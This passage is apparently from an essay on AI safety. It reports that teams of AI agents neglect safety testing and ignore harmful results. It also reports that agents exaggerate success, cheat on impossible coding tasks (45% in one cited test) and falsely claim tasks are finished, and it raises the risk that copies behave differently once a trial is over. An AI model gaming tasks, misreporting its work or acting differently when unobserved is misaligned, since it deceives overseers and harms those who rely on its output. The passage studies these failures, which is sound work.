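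With Claude Mythos Preview, programs built by a team of nine agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models. So neither a model's behaviour alone nor its results on one team task reliably predicts what a team of its copies will do on other tasks.

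Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the complete program was safe. When they saw a harmful result, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues compare this with studies of human bystanders, who are less likely to help when others are present. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably solve the problem, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety faults. The most reliable solution was for the team's manager to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it.

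All these models were trained with reinforcement learning, but a capped imitator could easily have the same weakness, since people behave this way in organisations too. The solution is also one that people use, as when factories and airlines employ safety officers.

Groups of AI agents can also develop behavior that testing each agent alone would not reveal. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a 2025 study in *Science Advances* in which populations of language models formed their own conventions, and biases appeared in the group even when individual agents had none.

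Long tasks are another reason for caution. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports sloppy work and exaggerated claims of success from AI agents. Its author often gives agents difficult, hard-to-check tasks and lets them run unsupervised for long periods, which probably makes such problems more common or easier to see. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. An assistant given only short, solvable tasks has little reason to cheat, but if one part in 100 of a long project is impossible, a project with 500 parts contains about five impossible ones.

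A frozen imitator is easier to test on long projects than a person. Everything it remembers about a project is in its notes and files, so testers can save these at any point and run the next session from them a thousand times, with a different temptation each time. At 50 times human speed, an operator could also watch a thousand copies work together for a subjective year in just over a week, before giving them anything important to do.

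Such a trial would be much better evidence than tests of one assistant, though the copies might behave differently once they had real power or knew that the trial was over. The evidence would also apply only to the weights tested. If the copies later gained a way to learn by changing their weights during use, the operator would have to keep repeating the trial.
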